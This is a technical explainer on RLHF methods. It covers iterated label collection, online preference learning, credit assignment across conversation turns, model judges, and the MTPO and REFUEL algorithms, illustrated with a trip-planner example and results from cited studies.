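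Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran a small experiment with four rounds of simulated labels. The policy had 410 million parameters, and each round collected labels for 1,000 requests. After one round, pushing the policy beyond a KL divergence of about 200 drove the gold score below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at such distances with every method of combining the labels. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

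Pooling the labels from all the rounds worked best. But by the fourth round, pooling gives the reward model four times as much data as in the first, so the benefit of newer labels can't be separated from the benefit of more labels. The team also tried discarding the old labels and training each reward model only on the latest 1,000 requests. The policy still did substantially better than in the first round, even though the reward model had no more data than the first one. This is good evidence that the age of the labels matters, although the team repeated this version only four times, compared with eight for the others.

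The starting point for each round's policy also mattered. Restarting from the original model each time, as Anthropic did, was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead, its faults carried over. Those policies over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A new reward model can give a bad habit a low score, but a policy whose replies have become nearly identical rarely produces the alternative that would score better. Restarting avoids this but discards whatever the policy had learned. Because the most successful runs restarted, they don't directly test the prediction by Gao and colleagues, in which each round continues from the last.

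Large developers have used more rounds than this. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes weekly batches of human labels and five successive versions of the chat model. Meta collected labels on the latest version's replies before training the next, because the reward model could quickly become less accurate on new kinds of reply. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems after training only on samples from the second. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data, which it says solved the problem.

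For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta used six rounds. It trained the policy with DPO, mainly on the most recent batches of labels, and trained the reward model on all of them. Neither project compared its schedule with collecting the same number of labels in one round, so the projects show that Meta thought the rounds were worth paying for, but not how much the rounds contributed.

### Updating after every 64 labels

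A developer can also update the models far more often than once a week. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper from March, compared four procedures. All of them started from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model:

| Procedure | Replies that get labelled | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two by the starting model | After all the labels are in |
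| Periodic | Two by the latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, retraining from the start on all labels so far |
| Online | Two picked at random from 16 by the current policy | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The most informative two of 16 by the current policy | After every 64 labels |

The online procedure first updates the reward model on each batch of 64 labels. The reward model then estimates the chance that one reply would beat another, and the policy's training signal is that chance minus one half. A reply with a 70% chance of winning gets +0.2, and the other reply gets −0.2.

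Models trained with earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The team prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. A nudge of 0.01 would turn signals of +0.20 and −0.20 into +0.21 and −0.19. Unusually, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent versions instead of the starting model, so the policy can change a lot if it changes gradually.

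The information-directed procedure also chooses which pair to label. It adds 100 sets of small networks to the reward model. Each set starts from different random values and gives its own prediction. The predictions mostly agree where the labels so far are enough to determine the answer, so the procedure picks the pair on which the predictions vary most.

One request in the paper asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The reward model would learn almost nothing from a label comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment.", but it would learn something from one comparing "positive" with "Neutral." For the trip planner, the procedure would tend to pair a plan with a question about the budget rather than with a nearly identical plan. This helps counter the loss of diversity, but only while at least one of the policy's 16 replies still asks that question.

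The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The periodic and online procedures also did much better than offline training.

All of these labels came from a reward model rather than people. The model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and had been trained on real human feedback. It chose between replies at random, using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, so its labels contained some noise. The same model then calculated the win rates on 1,000 new requests. If it had a bias, such as favoring long answers, a procedure that exploited the bias faster would look more efficient.

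People are also slower and less consistent. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 means more than 300 updates, and annotators have to answer before each one. This is close to the arrangement that caused OpenAI's quality problems in 2019.

The online versions also train the policy partly on the best- and worst-scoring of its 16 replies, while the offline version uses random pairs. The tenfold saving therefore can't be attributed to the timing of the labels alone.

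Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with 1 million labels under their method matching 1 billion under offline training. They didn't train a model on either number. They had 200,000 training requests, and fitted this curve to the win rates of each procedure:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each procedure. A larger b means the win rate approaches 100% faster. The team extended both curves and read off where they reached the same win rate.

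The tenfold saving was measured, but the 1,000-fold saving depends on the choice of curve and is very sensitive to b. The paper's rounded figures imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed procedure as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold. The 1,000-fold figure also assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many labels as anyone collected. If offline gains slow down more sharply than the curve allows, as the square-root law of Aouad and colleagues suggests they might, even a billion offline labels could fall short.

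### New labels or new samples

A policy can learn from new replies that nobody has labelled, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Both policies in Anthropic's controlled experiment trained this way, so new replies alone can't explain why workers preferred one of them. The policies differed in which replies people had labelled. The offline procedure in the Google DeepMind experiment also trained the policy on its own current replies.

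In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the model being trained write two replies at each training step and another language model choose between them. Human raters preferred the resulting models to ones trained with offline DPO. Offline DPO uses neither new replies nor new labels, so the gain could come from either.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, Tang and colleagues (2024) also found a clear advantage for online methods and tried to explain it. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data explained the gap by itself. Models trained offline were better at telling which of two replies people would prefer, but worse at writing good replies.

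Theory gives a reason to expect new samples to help even without new labels. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO need preference data covering a much broader range of replies than reinforcement learning does. DPO adjusts the probabilities of the replies in its dataset, and the probability it removes from a rejected reply can move to one that nobody has examined. In reinforcement learning, the policy will eventually generate that reply during training, and the reward model and KL penalty can then lower its probability.

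A reward model is still useful when new labels keep arriving. Asghari and colleagues also updated the policy online without a reward model, and the results were somewhat better than offline training but well below those of their online procedure, which uses one. With a reward model, a single label can change the scores of many replies that nobody has compared.

Generating samples costs much less than having people label them, so a developer using DPO might first have the model write new trip plans and score them with an existing reward model. That should work while the new plans resemble the ones annotators judged. But if annotators have never compared a plan with a question about the user's budget, scoring a thousand such questions adds no information about whether annotators prefer them to plans, and someone will have to label a few.

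## How does rewarding a whole conversation differ from rewarding one reply?

A labeller might compare two possible replies to a user, a trip plan and a question about the budget. Even a newly collected comparison records only which reply looked better before the user answered. A reward for the whole conversation also covers the user's answer and the plan the model writes after reading it.

### Bandits and sequences

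Standard RLHF treats each reply as a contextual bandit problem. The model sees the conversation so far, writes a reply and gets a reward. This formulation ignores any effect the reply has on later turns. *From r to Q* (2024) links it to the difficulty developers have had in teaching models to converse.

A Markov decision process also models what happens after a reply. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a conversation as H steps. At each step, the policy receives the state, which is everything said so far, and writes a reply. That reply and the user's response are then added to the history to form the next state. The policy doesn't control the user's messages, and it may get no score until the last step. The bandit is the special case where H equals 1.

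The two formulations judge a reply differently. A bandit score measures the reply itself. In the sequential problem, a reply is worth whatever it leads to:

Q(s, a) = average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the conversation so far, a is the reply, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the scores from this turn onwards, with the current policy writing all the later replies. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. If the only score comes at the end and γ is 1, Q is the expected final score after that reply. Averaging Q over all the replies the policy might write gives V(s), the value of the conversation before the policy replies. The advantage, Q − V, measures how much better a reply is than the policy's average reply.

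### The trip planner in numbers

Suppose 75% of annotators prefer the immediate plan to the budget question. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to these labels would score the plan about 1.1 points higher, so single-turn training would make plans more likely.

Suppose users later rate their trips from 0 to 10. A plan that suits the user's budget gets 8, and one that doesn't gets 3. A planner that guesses the budget is right 40% of the time, so planning immediately scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0 on average. If the planner asks first, 90% of users answer and get a plan that suits them, and 10% give up without a plan, which scores 0. If we subtract c points for the time and patience that asking takes, asking first scores 0.9 × 8 − c = 7.2 − c on average.

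When c is 0.5, asking the question is worth 6.7, and multi-turn training favours it. The immediate plan is better once c exceeds 2.2. A planner that guesses the budget correctly 80% of the time earns 7.0 without asking, so asking is worthwhile only if c is below 0.2. Single-turn training favours the immediate plan in all these cases, unless annotators can foresee the outcome and change their votes. Shani and colleagues use a similar case to argue that annotators usually can't, because the right choice depends on how the user reacts to the question and what the model does with the answer.

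Rewarding whole conversations doesn't always favour asking a question. The example so far assumes that a user who gets an unsuitable plan accepts it. If every such user complained and got a suitable plan one turn later, giving a plan immediately would be worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 7.7. This is more than asking the question is worth, because only users who needed the extra turn would have one.

Asking a question also has little value if the policy can't use the answer. If the current policy asks about the budget and then writes the same plan it would have written anyway, asking is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.5 = 4.0, and training will discourage it. The policy has to learn to use answers before it can learn that asking increases its reward.

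### Fewer labels and more noise

The same amount of conversation yields far fewer preferences between whole conversations than labels on single replies, and each preference is noisier. In the example, with c at 0.5, a conversation that starts with the question ends with a score of 7.5 or −0.5, and one that starts with the plan ends with 8 or 3. Suppose a judge compares one of each and always picks the higher score. The conversation that starts with the question wins only if the user answers it and the plan in the other conversation was based on a wrong guess, which happens in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of comparisons. A developer would need about 600 of these comparisons to tell 54% from an even split with reasonable confidence. About 16 first-glance comparisons would be enough to establish the 75% preference for the plan, even though the plan is the worse reply.

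Comparisons also don't record how much better one option is. The question would still win 54% of comparisons at any penalty for asking below 5 points, but its average score would fall below the plan's at a penalty of 2.2. A developer who cares about average satisfaction may therefore prefer numerical ratings, if users give them consistently.

Longer conversations make the problem worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, describes a software task in which the model took about 64 turns. If the model makes one bad decision at turn 3 and the task fails, dozens of sensible later turns receive the same penalty. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a single pass-or-fail score, the signal for each turn is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn task. This estimate is a rough scaling argument, not a measurement, but it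 explains why a method that works for one reply can fail for a long conversation.

### Dividing the credit between turns

The simplest approach gives every turn the conversation's final score. GRPO does this when a developer applies it to whole conversations, since every token the model wrote in a conversation gets the same relative score. This assumes that, over enough conversations, good turns will appear in high-scoring conversations more often than bad ones. That is true in the trip example, but one in ten good questions still gets a very low score because the user gave up.

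In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a score for each turn adds. In this benchmark, a language model plays a user in an emotional conversation, such as someone who has lost trust in the assistant after a mistake. After every reply, the simulator updates two numbers between 0 and 100, one for how upset the user is and one for how willing they are to engage. The final state determines the conversation's score, and a score of zero means the user ended up no better or worse than at the start.

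The team also turned each update into a score for that turn. It then subtracted the conversation's average turn score, so that the extra signal moves credit between turns without changing the conversation's total. Suppose three turns score 0.10, −0.02 and 0.04. Their average is 0.04, so the adjustments are +0.06, −0.06 and 0, which the team multiplied by 15 before adding them to the advantage from the final score. An 8-billion-parameter model gave these results:

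| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −22.4 |
| Final score only | −4.9 |
| Final score plus turn scores, not centred | +10.0 |
| Final score plus centred turn scores | +22.4 |

Training on the final score alone improved the model, but adding the turn scores improved it more. The same simulator supplied the training signal and graded these results. Under a different simulator, the fully trained model scored +16.6, so most of the gain carried over, but some of it was specific to the first simulator.

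Scoring each turn assumes that a reply's benefit shows up immediately. When an assistant planning a trip asks about the budget, the question might slightly irritate the user and lose points, even though it leads to a better trip. Labels have the same weakness when people compare options separately at each step. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, call the resulting credit myopic, because the labels record which option looked better at that step but can't be used to trace a later failure to an earlier choice.

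Developers can pass later scores back to earlier turns with discounted returns. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, used this method to train a model that solves maths problems by writing and running code in at most three turns. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a final score of 1 would become 0.81 for the first turn, 0.9 for the second and 1 for the third. The model averaged 51.3 on five maths tests, against 49.8 with ordinary GRPO. That gain also reflects partial credit the team gave to wrong answers whose code resembled that of correct ones. Discounting assigns credit by position, so an early question that decided the outcome gets less credit than a routine last step.

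If a developer adds the turn scores into one total at the end, the algorithm loses the information about which turn each score came from. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) describes a version of PPO that attaches each score to the last token of its own turn.

### Predicting the final score

A learned value function predicts the final score from an unfinished conversation, and each turn's credit is the change in that prediction. Suppose the trip planner currently asks about the budget 20% of the time, and the predicted score is 6.7 if it asks and 5.0 if it doesn't. The prediction at the start is then 0.2 × 6.7 + 0.8 × 5.0 = 5.34. When the planner asks, the prediction rises to 6.7, so the question's credit is +1.36. The prediction then rises to 7.5 if the user answers or falls to −0.5 if the user gives up, but the question's credit doesn't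 change because the user's decision comes after it. With one score for all turns, the same question would be rewarded or punished according to what that user did.

This works only if the predictions are accurate. *MICA* (2026), which trains models for emotional support, avoids value functions like PPO's because their errors can accumulate over a long dialogue. *VETTA* (2026) keeps value functions but learns separate values for turns and tokens, so the algorithm can credit both a useful reply and the words that mattered within it.

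Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, a paper from Meta, show that a value function also lets a developer use single-turn tools for the multi-turn problem. Their method has four steps:

1. Deploy the current policy and record complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. Label every reply with the total score that followed it, discounted by γ.
3. Train a reward model to predict that label from the conversation so far and the reply.
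4. Run ordinary single-turn GRPO with this reward model, then deploy the new policy and repeat.

The policy still writes one reply and gets one score, as in a bandit problem. But the score now estimates Q, the expected total reward from that reply through the rest of the conversation.

If the new policy's replies have at least as high a Q on average as the old policy's in every situation, its whole conversations will be at least as good on average. When the new policy writes only the first reply and the old policy writes the rest, the expected result is no worse than if the old policy had written them all. Letting the new policy write the second reply as well can't make it worse either, and so on to the end of the conversation. This guarantee assumes exact values of Q, so errors in the reward model weaken it.

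Exact values are hard to get for replies the old policy rarely wrote. If the planner almost never asks about the budget, the recorded conversations contain little evidence about asking. The coverage problem therefore affects estimates of a reply's consequences as well as first impressions of it. Jiang and colleagues suggest making the deployed model vary its replies more, for example by giving it a random tone or length. But the outcomes then reflect how the more varied policy, rather than the old one, continues each conversation, so the developer has to correct for the difference.

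The method outperformed both single-turn and multi-turn alternatives on six negotiation tasks. Language models played both sides, and a negotiation ends with a clear result. Conversations with people may not have one. For example, someone who asks for help planning a weekend may never report how it went.

### Sampling what comes next

A developer can also estimate a reply's value by generating several continuations from it and averaging their final scores. CollabLLM, a training method that rewards replies for their effect on later turns, does this with a simulated user. Sampling avoids the errors of a learned value function, but scores vary a lot from one continuation to the next. With four continuations of the plan and four of the budget question, the typical error in the estimated difference would be about 1.7 points, as large as the difference itself. With 16 of each, the error would fall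 to about 0.9.

The number of conversations grows quickly if the developer compares several replies at every turn. Four alternatives at each of six turns make 4⁶, or 4,096, conversations. *MICA* rejects full comparisons for that reason. It combines returns over the rest of the conversation with immediate scores for each turn, which takes less computation but compares replies made in somewhat different situations.

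Sampling also requires returning to the same point in the conversation. A real user who has answered the budget question can't go back and receive the plan instead. A simulated user can, but Zhang warns that restoring the text may not restore everything that affects the outcome. If the simulated user has a private budget of £200 on one run and £800 on the next, the comparison mixes the effect of the reply with that of the budget.

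Zhang counts 56 methods of credit assignment for language models up to July 2026 but does not rank them, because their papers use such different tasks and budgets. Credit assignment may not be worth the added complexity for short conversations. It matters more when an early choice can decide the outcome many turns later.

### Can a reward model judge more than the last reply?

All these methods need a final score. In a negotiation or a maths problem, the score comes from the result. For most conversations, a person or a model has to judge the whole conversation.

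Anthropic's 2022 reward models predicted workers' choices somewhat more accurately at the first turn than at later turns, where their accuracy stayed nearly constant as conversations got longer. But the two options in every comparison shared the same history and differed only in the next reply, so a model could do well on this test without being able to identify which of two complete conversations served the user better.

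Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model in *MUSIC* on pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. They started from an existing preference dataset, where the pairs differ only at the end. They cut each conversation at a random turn and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. In the preferred version, the assistant answers normally. In the rejected version, it first changes each user message into a related but different request, then writes a good answer to that. The changed request doesn't appear in the finished conversation, so the reader sees fluent replies that repeatedly fail to answer what the user asked. If the user asked for a cheap weekend in Lisbon, the rejected assistant might give good advice on cheap flights to Lisbon.

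This produced about 31,000 pairs without any human labels. The team trained one 9-billion-parameter reward model on these plus about 73,000 ordinary pairs, and a second on the ordinary pairs alone. They then used each model to choose replies in live conversations. At each of three turns, an assistant wrote 2, 4 or 8 replies and the reward model picked one to continue from. Gemini 1.5 Pro consistently preferred the conversations produced using the model trained with the added pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of replies to choose from. On RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test of reward models, the added pairs raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.2%. Reasoning questions improved most, from 78.6% to 82.5%, while ordinary chat fell from 91.9% to 91.6%.

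The main weakness is that Gemini 1.5 Pro both wrote the extra pairs and judged the results, so the reward model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human judges. They also did not compare their pairs with 31,000 extra ordinary pairs.

The rejected conversations are also worse at every turn. A reward model could identify them by their repeated irrelevant replies, without learning that a reply that looks unhelpful now might improve the conversation later. For the budget question, it would need examples where the less impressive opening leads to the better conversation.

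Length also makes whole conversations harder to reward. *LongRM* (2025) introduces a test of reward models on long texts and finds that existing models work reliably only on short ones. After extra training on long texts, an 8-billion-parameter model outperformed models of around 70 billion parameters.

### How well model judges do in 2026

Developers increasingly ask a general-purpose language model to judge conversations. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models available in May on pairs of conversations about research papers, medical studies and company reports. One conversation in each pair has a flaw in a single turn. To get credit, a judge has to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw.

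Judges found failing to ask for clarification the hardest flaw to catch. The team rated judges and pairs on the same scale, so the ratings give the chance that a judge gets a pair right. On a typical pair with this flaw, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would be right about 92% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 about 48%, and the weakest judge about 1%. Invented answers and needless refusals were much easier to catch.

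Some of this difficulty comes from the test itself. Weak judges tended to label almost any flaw as evasion, so they may have identified the worse conversation but given the wrong reason. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they also removed 17 pairs as ambiguous or mislabelled, and 11 of those were missing-clarification pairs. Even so, a developer who uses a mid-ranked judge to reward the trip planner can't assume that it will detect the missing budget question.

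Tang and colleagues also found a strong bias when a model judged conversations it had written. GPT-5.5 wrote the original set and ranked second among the judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. This adds to the doubt about *MUSIC*, which relied on one model to both write and judge conversations.

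How closely a model judge agrees with people depends on what it is asked to rate. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), where a simulated user talks to a coding assistant, a model judge reached 0.70 on how natural a dialogue sounded but 0.51 on whether it was logically coherent. In *ToolTurns* (2026), where assistants use software tools over several requests, the figures were 0.68 for whether the task succeeded and 0.53 for the quality of the dialogue.

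A good model judge can still have a low agreement score. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of long emotional-support conversations, the judge and the human raters gave exactly the same rating 87% of the time for one system, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.19. People had rated nearly every dialogue highly, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. People also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. A model judge giving yes-or-no verdicts matched 93% of those unanimous labels and did worse where people were divided.

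The developer still has to choose what the final score measures. *ToolTurns* ranked assistants by dialogue quality and by how often they completed the task, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.23. Training on dialogue quality could therefore produce a trip planner that is pleasant to talk to but books a hotel the user can't afford.

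## Does training on comparisons of whole conversations work better?

Training on whole conversations beat training on single replies in the first two direct tests, both from 2024. The advantage was very large in one experiment and slight in others. In the main experiments, one language model played the human user and another judged the results.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Shani and colleagues, at Google and Tel Aviv University, call their method multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO). A judge compares two complete conversations that start from the same request and picks the better one. These labels are used to train a preference model to predict the probability that the first of two complete conversations would be preferred.

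Unlike a reward model, a preference model compares two conversations without scoring either one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if planner A usually beats planner B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. But the combined preferences of many people can be circular. A group might prefer brief planners to thorough ones, thorough planners to chatty ones, and chatty planners to brief ones, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

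MTPO has no scores to maximize, so it searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If the three preferences in the circle are equally strong, the equilibrium is a planner that uses each style a third of the time, because any single style would win exactly half its comparisons against that mixture.

The policy gets there through self-play. It holds two conversations from the same starting point, the preference model compares them, and training makes the replies that tend to lead to wins more likely. The value of a reply y, given the conversation so far x, is:

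Q(x, y) = average chance of beating a conversation by the current policy − α × expected drift from the starting model

Here α sets the strength of the KL penalty. The rival conversation starts from the beginning, not from x, so a conversation that has already gone wrong has a low value whatever the planner writes next. That low value counts against the earlier replies that led there.

The update rule is:

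new π(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)^(αη) × π(y | x)^(1 − αη) × exp(η Q(x, y))

The algorithm blends the starting model μ with the current policy π, multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows with the reply's value, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The learning rate η sets the step size.

Suppose the trip planner asks about the budget 20% of the time, and a conversation that opens with the question beats one that opens with a plan 54% of the time. The question then wins 53.2% of comparisons against the planner's usual mixture of openings, and the plan wins 49.2%. With η at 5, one update raises the chance of asking from 20% to about 23%. If α is 0.02 and nothing else in the conversation changes, that chance settles at about 65% after repeated updates, where the advantage of asking balances the pull toward the starting model.

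MTPO learns which of two conversations was preferred but not by how much, so it can favour asking the question even when an immediate plan would be better for users on average.

Shani and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium. After t updates, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most a constant divided by t + 1, and the constant is larger for longer conversations and weaker penalties. The proof assumes exact Q-values and a separately adjustable probability for every reply in every situation. The version used to train real language models meets neither assumption, and it drops the term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

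Convergence also doesn't show whether the conversations are good by any standard other than the preference model's. If that model favours flattery, the equilibrium policy will too. Self-play adds no new labels to correct this, because the preference model is trained only once, on a stored set of comparisons.

### Teaching a simulated student

To test MTPO, the team created Education Dialogue, a set of conversations written by Google's Gemini Ultra. A teacher explains a topic, such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution, to a student who likes to learn in a particular way, perhaps through hands-on activities. The teacher doesn't know the student's preference at the start, and a student who has to learn another way may become frustrated, anxious or rude. Finding out the preference takes a turn but helps later in the conversation, much like asking about a travel budget.

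The team trained two small T5 models on these conversations, one to play the teacher and one the student, and then tried to improve the teacher. For multi-turn training, Gemini compared finished conversations. For the single-turn baselines, the teacher model wrote two replies at the same point, and the team obtained labels in two ways:

- **Expected effect:** Gemini read the conversation so far and predicted which reply would lead to a better interaction.
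- **Played-out continuations:** the teacher and student models continued the conversation from each reply, and Gemini compared the two results.

The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named method won, as judged by Gemini Ultra. Single-turn RLHF uses the expected-effect labels. Multi-turn RLHF uses an ordinary reward model that scores the finished conversation. The MTPO results are for MTPO-τ, the better of two variants.

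| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF against the starting model | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| Multi-turn RLHF against the starting model | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |

Comparing multi-turn with single-turn RLHF is the fairest test of whole-conversation feedback, because both use a Bradley–Terry reward model, whereas MTPO changes both the kind of feedback and the training method. With the smaller models, multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF in only 54.8% of comparisons, which could be luck. In a repeat with three training runs per method and a different judge, it won 60%, with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs.

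With the larger models, 82% is too big a win to dismiss that way. Some of it seems to come from a weaker opponent, though, because single-turn RLHF improved less on its starting model at this size than at the smaller one. The 95.1% figure is also slightly inconsistent with the reverse comparison in the same table, which is reported as 6.9% and so implies 93.1%.

MTPO-τ generates its training conversations with a blend of the current policy and the starting model. Shani and colleagues suspect this helps because a policy that has become too predictable produces two nearly identical conversations and learns little from a comparison between them.

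The baseline with played-out continuations appears only in the trials with the other judge, Flan-T5 XL, a 3-billion-parameter model. With the same judge and task, MTPO-τ won 63% of comparisons against the RLHF version of this baseline and 73% against the version that used a self-play method for single replies. Surprisingly, playing out the continuations gave the RLHF baseline no advantage over predicting them, as the played-out version won 48.5% of comparisons with the expected-effect version.

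The single-turn teachers' labels had problems besides ignoring what came next. Shani and colleagues point out that such labels go out of date, because they reflect how the old policy would have continued the conversation. If the original teacher asks how the student likes to learn and then lectures anyway, the label will count against asking, even after training has produced a teacher who would use the answer. Each label also compares two replies to the same history, so it can't show that the whole line of conversation was a mistake.

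A win in Education Dialogue doesn't mean the student learned more. Gemini was instructed to consider qualities other than whether the student understood the topic, such as the teacher's clarity and enthusiasm and how comfortable the student felt asking questions. In one example conversation, the teacher wrongly lists "Ottoman Russia" among the Central Powers of the First World War, and the student ends by claiming to understand.

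Shani and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed to match Gemini's preferences, so they treat Gemini's judgments as correct and human ratings as only a proxy. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of the algorithm but weak evidence that people would prefer the trained teacher.

### Selling a car

In the team's second task, Car Dealer, one model plays a car dealer and another plays the customer. The dealer's reward is the sale price, so it doesn't depend on a judge's taste. For MTPO, the team used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the sale prices from two conversations into a preference between them.

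| Source of feedback during training | Reward-based method | MTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Actual prices, or comparisons calculated from them | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Models trained on stored comparisons | 53.2 | 58.6 |

These averages come from five training runs, with margins of error of 0.2 to 0.3. MTPO, learning from comparisons, did about as well as the reward-based method when that method could see the actual prices, and clearly better when both had to learn from stored comparisons. The second result is odd because the Bradley–Terry formula generated the comparisons, so the reward model's assumptions were correct. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model.

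Every method in this experiment trained on whole conversations. The results support using comparisons in place of numerical rewards, but they don't show whether training on whole conversations works better than training on single turns.

### Conversations the model didn't write

Single-turn training has another weakness that better labels can't fix. It usually treats everything before the last reply in a stored conversation as one long request. Another model wrote the earlier replies in that request, but in use the policy has to continue from its own. If the stored trip conversations all include an early question about money, the planner gets no practice at noticing in the fourth turn that it hasn't asked about money.

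Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, show how this distribution shift can build up. They compare the trained policy with the one that wrote the stored conversations. The difference between their expected total scores is at most:

R × (H ε₁ + (H − 1) ε₂ + … + ε_H)

R is the maximum score for one turn, H is the number of turns, and ε_i measures how far the two policies' replies differ at turn i. A difference at the first turn counts H times because it can affect all H turns. If every ε_i equals ε, the sum is 15ε for five turns and 55ε for ten, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the possible damage.

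The quadratic growth is a worst case, since a user can correct the conversation by saying, for example, "you haven't asked what I can spend". It also depends on scoring every turn. If only the final result counts, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows in proportion to the number of turns.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measures this drift by comparing the histories of agents with those of the expert model they had learned to imitate. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until about turn 30 and then kept widening. Random samples of the expert's own histories stayed close to each other throughout.

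### Two endings from one opening

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, designed a method called REFUEL to address both the mismatch in histories and the neglect of later turns. Each round works as follows:

1. The current policy talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. At that turn, the policy writes two replies and continues the conversation from each of them to the end.
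3. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
4. Training adjusts the policy's relative preference for the two replies to match the difference between the scores.

The last step minimises this squared error:

[ (1/η) × (log(π_new(y | s) / π_old(y | s)) − log(π_new(y′ | s) / π_old(y′ | s))) − (r − r′) ]²

Here s is the shared history, y and y′ are the two replies, and r and r′ are the scores of the conversations that followed. As in DPO, the policy's probabilities replace a second model, in this case the value network that MTPO requires.

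The score difference between a single pair of conversations is noisy. Suppose the conversation with the budget question scores 7.5 and the one with the immediate plan scores 3. With η at 0.1, training on this pair alone would multiply the odds of asking by e^0.45, or about 1.57. In another pair, the user gives up after the question and the guessed plan happens to suit, so the scores are −0.5 and 8, which would cut the odds by more than half. Minimising squared error over many pairs fits the average difference, which is 1.7 points in the trip example and raises the odds by about 19%. Unlike MTPO, REFUEL takes account of how much better one conversation was than the other.

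Gao, Zhan and colleagues prove that if the regression is accurate, REFUEL can match any policy that its training conversations cover. It can't be expected to learn a strategy that the current policy never uses.

They tested REFUEL on Llama 3 8B, with the larger Llama 3.1 70B playing the user in conversations of up to five turns. GPT-4 compared the results with conversations by the untrained 8B model. The table gives win rates for REFUEL and for three baselines that use REBEL, the single-turn method on which it builds:

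| What training scores | Earlier turns come from | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply | Stored conversations | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Last reply | Current policy | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Final outcome | Stored conversations | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Final outcome (REFUEL) | Current policy | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

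Generating conversation histories with the policy itself raised the average by about 2.7 points, as did scoring the final outcome. Doing both raised it by 5.1 points. Compared with the first baseline, REFUEL was worse at the opening turn and about 10 points better at the fourth and fifth, as one would expect if errors build up.

Its lead over the best single-turn baseline, the second row, was only 2.4 points on average and 0.8 at the last turn. Each win rate comes from 500 conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points, so many of the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. The last-reply baselines also trained only on the final turn of each conversation, while the other methods trained on earlier turns too. No baseline scored every reply on its own merits, so some of the gain attributed to looking ahead may come from training on more turns.

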